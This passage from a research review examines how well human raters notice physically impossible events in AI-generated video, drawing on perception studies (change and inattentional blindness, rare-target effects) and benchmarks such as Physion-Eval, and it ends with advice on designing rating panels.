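Some false beliefs produce only one of the two mistakes. The students who watched wooden balls accepted impossibly fast falls, but they also accepted nearly correct ones. Raters like them would miss violations but flag few sound clips, so J would be near zero. Side-by-side comparisons might help. Vicovaro describes studies in which children watched a heavy and a light ball fall on two screens and judged equal speeds more correct than unequal ones, although they had predicted otherwise. But one film in each unequal pair ran at half speed, and the children might have accepted a smaller difference.

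### Asking raters to explain themselves

Asking raters to reason aloud could help them correct a false intuition. Smith and colleagues cite a theory that people can override their first impressions with explicit knowledge if they have time to reflect. Research on teaching also suggests that students tend to keep their misconceptions until a teacher openly discusses and refutes them. The wording of the request may matter too. Vicovaro describes people who made wrong predictions about friction when they reasoned in the abstract but right ones when they imagined pushing the object. However, imagining the event doesn't reliably help. In the 1985 study, telling adults to picture the motion did not improve their choices from still pictures of the curved tube.

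Explaining an answer could also mislead raters by replacing a correct impression with a false rule. A rater who sees two bottles of different weights land together might at first find nothing wrong, then change the answer while explaining it because they believe heavy things fall faster. Smith and colleagues point out that people's verbal descriptions of motion often contain the same errors as their drawings.

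The most relevant experiments changed how people answered, but did not compare silent raters with talking ones. Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini describe one in which people imagined a ball falling off a raised surface. Those who pressed a button when they thought it had landed gave answers more consistent with physics than those who estimated the time on a rating scale. Hecht and Bertamini's results suggest that the order of questions may also matter. Among students who first marked the point of greatest speed on a drawing of a throw, 35 to 37 per cent then said that the ball speeds up and later slows down, compared with 53.6 per cent of another group who answered the verbal question first. The groups differed, so the order may not be the cause.

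A cautious procedure is to record the rating before asking for a reason, and to keep that rating even if the rater later doubts it. The rater may have made up the reason afterwards, but it can still reveal a false belief. If several raters write that "the heavy one should have landed first", an analyst knows to check their ratings of other falling objects.

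## Violations missed because nobody was looking

A rater who knows how a cup should fall can still approve an impossible fall if their attention is elsewhere when it happens. Psychologists describe two such failures. In *change blindness*, people do not notice that something has changed between one view of a scene and the next. In *inattentional blindness*, they miss something in plain view because they are focused on something else.

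A viewer can notice that a red cup has turned blue between two shots only by remembering the red one, because neither shot looks wrong by itself. But a cup that hangs in the air stays in view, so the viewer has to pay attention but doesn't have to compare it with an earlier shot.

### Changes across a cut

For *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, Levin and Simons (1997) made short films in which an object, or even the only actor, changed at a cut. In some, a person gets up from a chair, the camera angle changes, and a different person finishes the action. Of 40 people who watched such films, 67 per cent did not notice the switch, though they could describe the action accurately. The actors did not look especially alike. According to a review by Simons and Levin, *Change blindness* (1997), viewers had little trouble spotting the switches when told to look for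 changes.

Watching a film cut closely resembles rating generated video. Suppose a woman wearing a scarf begins a gesture in one shot and finishes it in the next with her neck bare. This is impossible, because she had no time to take the scarf off. If the second shot could be set an hour later, she could have taken it off between shots. A test of raters that uses cuts therefore has to make it clear that the action is continuous.

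Cuts hide changes because they replace the whole picture at once. An object that vanishes mid-shot normally produces a brief, local motion signal that draws attention to the spot. At a cut, these signals come from all over the picture, so the one from the missing object doesn't stand out.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested this explanation with 48 photographs. They alternated each one with an altered version in which something had moved, changed colour or disappeared. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds, and the sequence ran until the viewer found the change or a minute had passed. Each experiment had ten participants, who knew there would be changes.

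Without the blank screens, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average. With the blanks, they took 4.7 seconds for changes to something central to the scene and 10.9 seconds for changes to something marginal. "Central" meant that at least three of five other people had mentioned the object when describing the scene, and "marginal" meant that none had. The marginal changes took longer to find even though they covered a larger area, and a few took over 50 seconds. People were much faster when told beforehand which object would change, so the blanks had not simply made objects hard to see. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people perceive a change only in something they are attending to, and otherwise have to check the scene item by item.

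Eleven seconds is longer than any of the clips in *Physion-Eval*. A scarf disappears at a cut only once, so a rater also has fewer chances to notice it than the people in this experiment, who saw the change again every 0.64 seconds.

People can also miss changes within a single shot. Simons and Levin describe an experiment in which patches of dots flashed on the picture at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windscreen. The dots did not cover the changed object, but people still needed time and effort to find it. A splash or an explosion in a generated clip might also hide a change elsewhere in the frame. Very gradual changes can escape notice too, because their signal is too weak to attract attention.

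Even people who are attending to the right object may miss a violation. Simons and Levin had an experimenter stop pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people then carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a different experimenter, hidden behind the door, took the first one's place. Only about half of the pedestrians noticed, although the two experimenters differed in height, clothing, haircut and voice. The researchers suggest that people remember the gist of a scene, such as "a student asking the way", and assume that the details have stayed the same. They expect anyone would notice an actor turning into a skunk, because that changes the gist.

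This helps reconcile these results with the high scores on *IntPhys 2*, whose annotators were looking for impossible events. A rater following the story of a clip is more likely to miss an error that doesn't change the story.

### Missing what is in plain view

In the best-known study of inattentional blindness, *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one team in white and the other in black. Each person counted one team's passes. In a harder version, they kept separate counts of bounced passes and passes through the air. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players and was visible for five seconds.

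"Gorillas in Our Midst" (1999) tested whether people counting basketball passes in a video would notice a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella walking through the game. Of the 192 people whose answers were analysed, 46 per cent did not report the intruder, even when asked directly whether they had seen it. Half of the videos were composites in which the players looked transparent, which made the task harder. With ordinary footage, a third of people still missed the intruder.

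People's task affected what they noticed. The harder counting task raised the share of people who missed the intruder from 36 to 55 per cent. Among people who watched the gorilla version, 58 per cent of those following the black team noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27 per cent of those following the white team. The intruder crossed the paths of the players and balls that people were watching, so looking in the right place did not ensure that they saw it. Each of the 16 versions of the experiment had only 12 people, so the results for any single version are rough.

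A gorilla at a basketball game is strange but physically possible. Simons and Chabris describe an older experiment that came closer to a permanence violation. Neisser and Becklen (1975) superimposed films of a hand-slapping game and a ball game, and viewers had to follow one and ignore the other. At one point a player threw the ball out of the game, and the players mimed their passes for 20 seconds. None of the 24 viewers spontaneously reported that the ball was missing.

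Forgetting probably does not explain why people fail to report such things. Becklen and Cervone (1983) stopped a similar film while the woman with the umbrella was still on the screen, and only 7 per cent of viewers mentioned her, compared with 35 per cent of those who watched the whole film. If viewers had been forgetting her, stopping early should have helped. Questioning raters the moment a clip ends is therefore unlikely to recover much of what they missed.

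Expertise does not prevent inattentional blindness either. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Eighty-three per cent of the radiologists did not see it, and eye tracking showed that most of those had looked directly at its location. In a follow-up, Williams and colleagues found that experience also did not protect radiologists against missing something medically important.

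A rater's instructions can have the same effect as counting passes. A rater checking whether milk is pouring correctly may miss a spoon floating up behind the jug. Asking the same rater to judge picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt during the same viewing probably makes such misses more likely, as the harder counting task did.

Expectations can also make people report an event that never happened. Kuhn and Land (2006) studied a trick in which a magician throws a ball into the air and catches it, then only pretends to throw it again. Many viewers report that the ball left the hand and vanished on the way up, especially if the magician's eyes follow the imaginary ball. The ball stays in the hand during the fake throw, so a rater who flagged the vanishing in a film of the trick would be raising a false alarm. The same tendency could make raters miss a violation if they fill in part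 of a movement that a generated clip leaves out.

### Where people look in generated clips

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips, some real and some AI-generated. Half the scenes came from the Physics-IQ films of physical experiments and the rest from professional stock footage. For the first 20 clips, people only had to describe in one sentence what happened. For the next 20, they had to say whether each clip was AI-generated and, if so, what made it look unrealistic.

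When people were looking for signs of AI in the generated clips, their eyes moved further between fixations (pauses when the gaze rests on one spot), and each fixation was shorter. In one generated clip, a burning stick on a rotating apparatus bursts a balloon, and the stick turns into two. People who only had to describe the clip looked mostly at the balloon, while those looking for AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the apparatus.

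Another generated clip shows an orange ball rolling quickly across the scene while a tennis ball subtly changes from green to brown. People who judged the clip to be real had looked less at the tennis ball than those who identified it as generated. This fits the idea that they missed the error because they were watching something else. But people who notice a ball changing colour will probably keep looking at it, which could also explain the difference.

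Misses did not seem to come from a lack of effort. People who mistook a generated clip for a real one made more fixations than those who identified it correctly, perhaps because they kept searching for a fault.

Everyone described clips first and looked for AI second, so practice or tiredness, rather than the instructions, could explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues also compared five measures of eye movement in several ways, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. The study doesn't provide a hit rate for physical violations, because people were judging whether clips were synthetic, which they did correctly 66.4 per cent of the time.

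In a follow-up experiment in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another 40 people watched every clip twice before answering. A typical viewing contained only about 12 fixations, so nobody could inspect much of a busy scene in one pass. The study compared people's gaze with the predictions of a program that estimates which parts of a video attract the eye. For generated clips, the average correlation fell from 0.60 on the first viewing to 0.55 on the second. In a clip of a drinks dispenser, for example, people first watched the stream of juice. The second time, they paid more attention to the level of the liquid, which stayed the same while the juice poured.

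These viewers identified 78.4 per cent of the clips correctly, compared with 70.8 per cent for the physics clips in the first study. The second viewing may have helped, but the two studies also differed in their viewers and the exact clips they used.

Shi and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 50 more people watching clips from five other video generators. They trained a program to predict from these eye movements whether viewers would, on average, find a clip realistic. It was right for 71.3 per cent of the clips, compared with 55 per cent for always giving the more common answer. The program predicts viewers' opinions, so it cannot reveal a violation that fooled all of them. Eye tracking can show that a rater never looked at the faulty part of a clip, but the radiologists' results show that a rater can look at a fault without noticing it.

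### When violations are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when at most one item in ten contains one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

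A good video model may produce few violations, so raters who check its output may catch a smaller share of them and be wrong in a larger share of their flags. A hit rate from a test in which half of the clips are impossible could therefore overstate how well raters catch violations in everyday work.

The usual explanation is that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that this threshold changes while sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target is present, changes little. Feedback seems to play a large part. People who learn after every answer that "nothing there" was correct yet again become more reluctant to report a target.

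Raters of generated video often get no such feedback, because nobody has established the right answers. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, including one on road hazards, the rarity effect appeared only with feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder cases as members of the rare category. A rater who sees few real violations might similarly start flagging odd but possible events.

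Removing feedback does not always remove the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays without telling them whether their answers were right. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for some people and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about the search or something else.

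People missed rare targets more often than common ones, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. Mind wandering was self-reported, however, and the task, searching for letters, is duller than watching varied video clips. Still, a long session of mostly physically possible clips could produce the same lapses.

False alarms can help distinguish a higher threshold for flagging from wandering attention. Suppose a rater normally catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clips without violations, but catches only 65 per cent of violations when they are rare. If the rater's threshold has risen and sensitivity is unchanged, the false alarm rate should fall to about 1.5 per cent. If the rater daydreams through 28 per cent of the clips and passes them all, the rate should fall only to about 7 per cent. The cause matters because a new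 instruction about when to flag might correct the threshold, but it would not stop the daydreaming.

### Overconfidence about noticing

People overestimate how much they would notice. In a study by Levin and others (2000), participants predicted 83 per cent success at detecting changes that only 11 per cent of viewers had detected. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports these figures and investigates when this overconfidence occurs.

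In one experiment, students saw a picture of a room, a blank screen for a fifth of a second, and then the same picture with one object replaced by another. Twenty-three students knew something would change. Another 102 thought they were searching the first picture for a pair of glasses, and learned about the change only afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for pictures with different numbers of objects.

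| Objects in the picture | Looking for a change (%) | Searching for glasses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 65 |
| 7 | 80 | 41 |
| 10 | 50 | 9 |

The students searching for glasses could study the first picture for as long as they liked, while the others had only two seconds. The searchers still did much worse, especially when there were many objects.

Two further groups of 25 students saw the same changes with arrows pointing to them and judged whether they would have noticed each one without help. Those who imagined looking for a change said they would have noticed it 71 per cent of the time, close to the actual 78 per cent across all the pictures. Those who imagined not expecting a change predicted 68 per cent, but only 38 per cent of the students searching for glasses had noticed it. Students therefore greatly overestimated what they would notice when they weren't looking for changes.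 In a second experiment, students who considered both situations predicted a difference of about 11 percentage points, which was still far too small.

Someone who prepares test clips for raters is in the same position as the students who saw the arrows. The person who deleted a cup from a clip finds its disappearance obvious, so their impression is a poor guide to how many raters will notice it.

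Overconfidence can also lead raters to assume that nothing happened because they noticed nothing. Beck and colleagues give the example of a witness who did not see a handbag disappear from a chair. If the witness believes that anyone would notice such a thing, they may testify confidently that nobody took it. A rater who reasons the same way may be sure that a clip contains no violation, so a high confidence score does not rule out a miss.

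## Tests of ordinary viewers on AI-generated video

Laboratory clips usually contain one deliberate error. AI-generated clips can contain several, along with odd textures and other flaws that have little to do with physics. The most direct test of ordinary raters on such clips is *Physion-Eval*, in which Zhang and colleagues asked 16 untrained viewers whether short, silent clips looked physically realistic.

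### How well the viewers did

The researchers started with real clips. Some showed physical processes, such as moving liquids and reflections, filmed in the third person. The rest showed kitchen work, such as cutting and pouring, filmed from the cook's point of view. The researchers then gave the first frame of each clip and a caption to five video models (Kling 2.5, Wan 2.2, Hailuo 2.3, Veo 3.1 Fast and Sora 2), which generated their own versions of the event.

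The researchers randomly sampled 1,500 real clips and kept the 1,121 whose generated versions contained clear glitches. They cut the first 20 frames from every clip to remove flaws that appear as a generated video starts, and never showed anyone both versions of the same event. The viewers saw equal numbers of real and generated clips in random order and made over 12,000 judgements, or about 750 each.

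Zhang and colleagues scored the viewers with Youden's J, which ranged across generators from 0.249 to 0.371 for third-person clips and from 0.484 to 0.618 for first-person clips. The best AI model on the same test scored only 0.191 and 0.098, respectively.

The hit rate equals J plus the false alarm rate. The table shows the hit rates that four of the scores imply if viewers wrongly flagged 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the real clips.

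| Clips | J | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5, third person | 0.249 | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, third person | 0.355 | 41% | 46% | 56% |
| Kling 2.5, first person | 0.484 | 53% | 58% | 68% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, first person | 0.585 | 64% | 69% | 79% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people "reliably detect" physical inconsistencies. The viewers did better than guessing, but readers could take the phrase to mean that they caught nearly everything. On Kling's third-person clips, they could have caught half of the glitches only if they also rejected a quarter of the real clips, which is unlikely because they were told to accept anything without a clear glitch. Their J on those clips is close to the 0.21 that volunteers scored on inconsistent shadows. The phrase fits the first-person clips better, but even there viewers could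 have missed up to 38 per cent of the glitches from the generator with the highest J.

### Which glitches they caught

In third-person clips, viewers did best when solid objects moved wrongly or soft ones changed shape wrongly, and worse on errors involving light and heat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors in movement and shape are easier to see, and that judging light and heat may take expert knowledge. The low scores on light are consistent with the results for shadows and reflections.

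Viewers showed a similar pattern on the first-person clips, doing best on cutting, breaking, mixing and soft materials, and worse on heat, friction, liquids and grains. Liquids may be hard to judge because people accept a wide range of speeds for flowing water.

Viewers also scored higher when the process was fast, and J rose with speed for all three generators in this analysis. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the speed of each process from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of three physicists (a correlation of 0.74 on 335 clips). People have less time to see a fast event, which should make errors harder to spot, so the more likely explanation is that video models make bigger mistakes with fast events. The models produced convincing flames and sunsets, but in one generated clip a hydraulic press crushed an object that then partly recovered its shape, and in another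 a dropped plate stayed whole.

J therefore depends on the clips as well as the viewers. The higher scores on first-person clips probably come from the clips themselves rather than from more careful viewing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that video models were trained on less first-person footage and have trouble with the strong camera movement. The type of error may matter too, since objects that appear, vanish or change identity were among the most common faults in first-person clips, and the annotators for *IntPhys 2* caught nearly all violations of that kind.

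### Why the scores could be too high or too low

Choosing clips with clear violations probably raised the scores, because viewers would miss a larger share of less clear ones. The instruction to accept doubtful clips probably lowered the scores by making viewers more reluctant to flag violations. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so the two may not cancel out.

A more serious problem is that every clip with a glitch was generated and all the others were real. *PhysicalRealismBench*, a rival test from the AI company Reka, criticizes this design for mixing up whether a clip is generated with whether it contains a glitch. Reka was writing about AI judges, but the criticism applies equally to people. A viewer who rejected every clip that looked waxy and artificial would get a good J without noticing any physical errors.

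The differences between categories suggest that viewers were responding at least partly to physics, because an artificial look alone should not make broken solids so much easier to catch than wrong light. But video models may also produce more visual defects when objects break or deform. Adding generated clips without impossible events would help to separate these explanations. If viewers rejected those clips more often than real ones, they would be reacting to something else. Reka addresses this problem by rendering each of 250 simulated scenes twice, once correctly and once with a single violation, and ordinary viewers could take a similar test.

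Sixteen viewers are also too few to represent ordinary raters. If individual J scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 16 people could be off by 0.08 in either direction, however many clips each person watched. Small groups are common in this field. Shi and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers usually recruit raters directly and that many papers omit basic details, such as how many raters took part or how they were trained.

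Several of the researchers, including Zhang, work for Physion Labs, which describes its product as a "trust layer" for video generation. The company benefits commercially from evidence that generated videos are full of glitches and that existing AI judges miss them. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers have published the benchmark so that others can check it. But it would be useful for a group without a commercial interest to repeat the study, especially since the researchers used their own judgement to decide which glitches were clear.

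### What trained annotators found

The second stage of *Physion-Eval* shows how many glitches a much more thorough check can find. Zhang and colleagues recruited 90 annotators with degrees in science or engineering and gave them six training sessions. Two annotators examined each generated video independently, and a senior annotator reviewed their work and settled disagreements. Annotators could play the video in slow motion. For each glitch, they recorded the type, the severity, an explanation and the time to a tenth of a second.

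Viewers found at least one glitch in 83.3 per cent of the third-person videos and 93.5 per cent of the first-person ones. Their average severity scores were mostly around 3 on a scale from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (clearly implausible).

The gap between these figures and the viewers' scores doesn't show how much a physics degree helps, because the annotators also had training, slow motion, sound, a list of faults to look for and a colleague to catch what they missed. Slow motion and the colleague's check may have mattered more than the degree, since physics teachers do no better than students at judging wheels by eye.

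The annotators' figures also lack a false alarm rate, because they cover only generated videos. Someone whose job is to explain what is wrong with a generated video may report a fault where there is none. The type of fault the annotators reported most often, an abrupt change in an object's texture or fine detail, is one that many raters would call poor picture quality. The percentages might be lower if they counted only impossible events.

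The annotators' count can still be used to estimate roughly how many of the clips that viewers approve are faulty. Suppose ordinary viewers check 1,000 third-person clips from Kling 2.5. At the annotators' rate for that generator, 738 of them would contain a glitch. With a J of 0.249 and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the viewers would flag 258 of the faulty clips and pass the other 480, along with 236 of the 262 sound clips. About 67 per cent of the approved clips would be faulty, compared with 74 per cent of all clips before the check. The result is almost the same with a false alarm rate of 2 or 20 per cent. The true percentage is probably higher, because the viewers' J comes from clips with clear glitches.

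Viewers were much better at catching glitches in first-person clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, but the annotators found faults in 97.5 per cent of these videos. By the same calculation, about 93 per cent of the clips that viewers approved would be faulty. A good rater's approval can therefore be weaker evidence that a clip is free of faults than a poor rater's, if the good rater is judging a set with many more faulty clips.

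### Real or generated?

In other studies, some with far more participants, viewers judged whether clips were real or generated. The results give some idea of how often viewers notice anything wrong with the output of newer models, but they don't measure how often viewers spot physically impossible events.

*The Turing Reel*, from Runway, a company that makes video generators, tested the most viewers. Each of 1,043 people watched 20 five-second clips, half of them real and half made by the company's Gen-4.5 model from the first frame of a real clip. They were right 57.1 per cent of the time, which gives a J of 0.14. They did better on clips of people (58 to 65 per cent) than on clips of animals and architecture (45 to 47 per cent).

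Runway announced that fewer than 10 per cent of people could tell AI-generated video from real video, because only 99 of them got at least 15 of 20 clips right. Twenty clips are too few to support that claim. Someone who identifies 70 per cent of clips correctly on average would still score below 15 more often than not. The 99 who passed were not necessarily more skilled than the rest. If everyone had the average 57.1 per cent chance of getting each clip right, about 83 people would have passed by luck. That average is the more useful result, though it comes from Runway, which benefits when its videos look real.

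Studies of other recent generators give very different results. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of almost 18,000 videos, and could answer "uncertain" or look at a sheet of 16 still frames. They recognised 60.3 per cent of the generated videos, but the rate varied widely between generators. *DF26* (2026) covers Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and LTX 2.3, with 118 judgements each for the Kling and Veo clips. The table compares these results with Runway's.

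| Generated clips | Called generated | Real clips called generated | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4.5 | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.14 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 24.0% | 0.35 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 24.0% | 0.24 |
| LTX 2.3 | 25.2% | 24.0% | 0.01 |
| OmniWeaving, crisis events | 75.8% | 22.8% | 0.53 |
| Kling, crisis events | 45.1% | 22.8% | 0.22 |
| Seedance 2.0, crisis events | 40.7% | 22.8% | 0.18 |

People said LTX clips were generated about as often as they said real clips were, as expected if they couldn't tell the difference. People in Runway's test were much more likely to say a clip was generated, even when it was real, which is why the middle columns alone make it look as if people recognise Gen-4.5 clips better than Veo 3.1 clips.

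These figures also suggest a limit on how many violations people noticed. Suppose that viewers who notice a giveaway always answer "generated", and that otherwise they give this answer as often as they do for real clips. If H is the share of generated clips they call generated and F is the share of real ones, the share of generated clips in which they notice a giveaway is

(H − F) / (1 − F)

This gives 24 per cent for Gen-4.5, 31 per cent for Veo 3.1 and 2 per cent for LTX 2.3. Viewers can also recognise AI video by odd faces and textures, so the share of clips in which they noticed an impossible event is probably lower. The calculation cannot show whether the other clips contained violations that viewers missed or contained none.

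How a clip was made can affect detection as much as the model's quality does. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), people recognised 79 per cent of generated clips when the model had animated a still image, 49 per cent when it had extended a real video beyond its borders, and 43 per cent when it had worked from text alone. They also mistook 36 per cent of the real clips for generated ones. The study used three generators, so differences between them may explain part of the gap.

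Groups of ordinary viewers don't seem to perform well on average even when they include a few specialists. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists labelled 22 clips. They recognised only 44.5 per cent of the fakes and wrongly doubted 33.1 per cent of the real clips, a J of 0.11. Because the group had so few specialists, its average is weak evidence of how well specialists perform.

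### What the question and the scenes change

The eye-tracking studies by Shi and colleagues come closer to a test of physics because they used filmed experiments from the Physics-IQ benchmark. In the first study, people correctly classified 70.8 per cent of clips of experiments but only 62.0 per cent of clips based on stock footage of nature, food and sport. Errors may have been easier to see in the experiments because each showed a distinct physical event.

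Twenty-five of the 40 people said they tried to spot generated clips by looking for specific things that did not make sense, such as events that defied the laws of physics. The other 15 relied on a general impression, such as artificial textures or a scene that looked too perfect. So correctly identifying a clip as generated doesn't always mean that the viewer noticed a violation. The same is true of still images, for which Kamali and colleagues listed broken physics as one of five kinds of clue.

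In the follow-up, people watched each clip twice and were 78.4 per cent accurate, which corresponds to a J of 0.57. Veo 3.1 generated the clips, and J for that model was only 0.24 in *DF26*. In *Physion-Eval*, J for the Fast version of the same model was 0.355 on third-person clips and 0.585 on first-person ones. The studies differ in their scenes, questions, instructions and number of viewings, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. A single figure for how well people spot errors in Veo's videos would be meaningless without a description of the test.

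Shi and colleagues' last group of 50 viewers saw the same kinds of experiment from five other generators, including Sora 2, Kling 3.0 and Gen-4.5. Viewers who recognised a clip as generated rated its realism from 1 to 5, and the researchers recorded a 5 when a viewer thought a generated clip was real. Of the 300 generated clips, 165 scored above the midpoint. One video of falling dominoes averaged 1.0, while a clip from Sora 2 averaged 4.5. Because the ratings measure overall realism, a high score could mean either that the physics was right or that viewers missed an error.

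### Errors that the clip cannot reveal

Raters cannot see some errors, however carefully they watch. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) studied generated videos of robots handling objects. Some prompts specified a property that the opening frame did not show, such as tea as thick as molasses inside an ordinary teapot. All four video models in the study produced a plausible pour, but none showed thick tea. In Wan 2.2's video, the tea poured like water.

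A rater who sees only the clip has no reason to object, because thin tea does pour like that. The clip is wrong only in relation to the prompt. This mismatch matters to anyone who wants to use generated video to predict the effects of a robot's actions, because a robot that expects a liquid to flow like water will mishandle molasses.

Annotators gave each video two scores from 1 to 4. One was for visible physics, such as contact and motion, and the other was for whether the outcome reflected the stated property, which was thickness, weight, elasticity or the condition of a surface. Of 119 videos with a hidden property, 47 scored 3 or 4 for visible physics. Of those 47, 34 (72 per cent) did not reflect the property.

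One model, MAGI, accounts for 21 of the 34 plausible videos that ignored the stated property. Its robots often barely moved and completed the task in only 6.7 per cent of its videos in this set, yet it had the highest average score for visible physics. A robot that does almost nothing has few chances to break a physical law. Excluding MAGI, 13 of the remaining 26 plausible videos ignored the stated property, so the problem isn't limited to clips in which little happens.

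Conversely, 15 of the 28 videos that did reflect the property had implausible visible physics. In one, a very heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed in place, but the robot's hand passed through it. A single "physics" score would hide the difference between this video and the thin tea video.

Milkey and colleagues also compared each video with one made from the same frame and task, but with a description that matched the frame. Adding the hidden property lowered the average score for visible physics by 0.28 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.085). How plausible a video looked was therefore a poor guide to whether the model had ignored the prompt.

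The exact percentages depend on the models tested, two of which were small versions, and each model made only one video per prompt. A larger or newer model might follow such descriptions more often, but that would not help raters recognise its remaining failures. The annotators could score the hidden properties only because they knew what the prompt specified, so a rater who is expected to catch such errors needs to see the prompt as well as the video.

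## Designing a panel of raters and testing it

Anyone who sets up a panel to check generated video has to decide what the raters see, what questions they answer and how many of them judge each clip. Researchers have compared options for only some of these choices, and they have usually measured how closely raters agree rather than how many violations they catch. Even a carefully designed panel therefore needs to be tested on clips with known faults.

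### One clip or two

People agree with each other more when they compare two items than when they score one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings of three kinds. Five experts on each kind scored every picture from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as scores, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers.

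Comparing two items doesn't show whether either is acceptable. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of models that generate video with sound, therefore compares clips in pairs to judge how natural a voice sounds but scores each clip separately on the written text in the picture. Two clips full of gibberish text would tie in a comparison, and the result wouldn't show that both had failed. The experts in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) could answer "both good" or "both bad", which preserves some of this information.

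Rankings have the same weakness. The 34 evaluators for *PhysInOne* had to rank each group of videos without ties. The published scores of the ten models add up to 45, as they would if the worst video in each group got 0 and the best got 9. The average would then be 4.5 even if every video broke the laws of physics.

A panel that has to find violations should therefore judge single clips. Pairs are better for ranking models whose videos are similar. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) collected both single-clip scores and pairwise comparisons, and used the scores to check the comparisons and settle contradictions.

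### What to show the raters

A reference video can help when raters don't know what should happen, for example how fast a wheel should roll. In *PhysInOne*, the first of six ranking criteria was how closely the motion matched the reference in timing, direction and acceleration. Every evaluator saw the reference, so we can't tell from this study how much it helped. Seeing it may also have led them to mark down videos that showed a different but physically possible outcome.

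*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. When the AI model that wrote the checklists was given a reference video, its questions covered irrelevant details of the recording, and the resulting scores correlated less closely with people's ratings (0.42 instead of 0.48). A reference video could distract human raters in the same way.

Whether to show raters the prompt depends on what they are asked to judge. Pothiraj and colleagues told annotators to judge physics independently of the prompt, but raters need the prompt to notice that tea described as thick pours like water. In the study for *SPAR* (2026), raters saw a description of the event and scored physical plausibility and whether the event took place separately. The second score makes it possible to detect a model that avoids physical mistakes by showing almost nothing happening. A panel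 could ask about physics first, then reveal the prompt and ask about the event.

Raters for *SPAR* could also replay the videos. Replays probably help, because people look at different parts of a clip the second time, but the eye-tracking studies by Shi and colleagues don't show by how much.

Slow motion should help raters spot brief events, such as a ball rebounding before it touches the wall, but it also removes the timing that people use to judge gravity. Raters should therefore watch at normal speed first and slow the clip down only to search for brief faults. If the aim is to learn what an audience would notice, raters should see the clip only once, as the audience will.

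### One question or a checklist

Pothiraj and colleagues tested a checklist on videos that Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1 generated from descriptions of Physics-IQ experiments. For each description, an AI model wrote yes-or-no questions about objects, actions and physics. For a ball dropped on a pillow, the questions might be whether there is a ball, whether a grabber releases it, and whether the pillow gives way on impact. If the answer to one question is no, any questions that depend on it are automatically marked no.

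People answered 444 of these questions about 30 videos. The share of yes answers had a correlation of 0.80 with annotators' overall ratings of the same videos. The correlation fell to 0.75 without the rule about dependent questions, and to 0.68 when three direct scores for objects, actions and physics replaced the checklist. The checklist did better in this sample, but with only 30 videos the true value of the 0.80 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.90. For physics alone, the checklist's correlation with the ratings was only 0.57. Nobody had established which videos contained violations, so the comparison shows only that one set of opinions matches another.

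This checklist covers only what the prompt implies, and raters who focus on its questions may miss violations elsewhere in the clip. Under the rule about dependent questions, a video that never shows the ball falling also fails the physics questions without breaking a physical law. A panel can avoid both problems by first asking whether anything impossible happened, and by allowing "cannot tell" as an answer, as Bansal and colleagues did in *VideoPhy-2*.

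In *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter checklist for their benchmark, AV-Phys Bench. Three raters from a pool of ten judged whether each statement about a clip was true, for example that a ringing clock became quieter inside a padded box. The majority decided each answer, and a clip failed if it failed any statement. Clips from Veo 3.1 met 55 per cent of the physics statements on average, but only 22 per cent of the clips met all of them.

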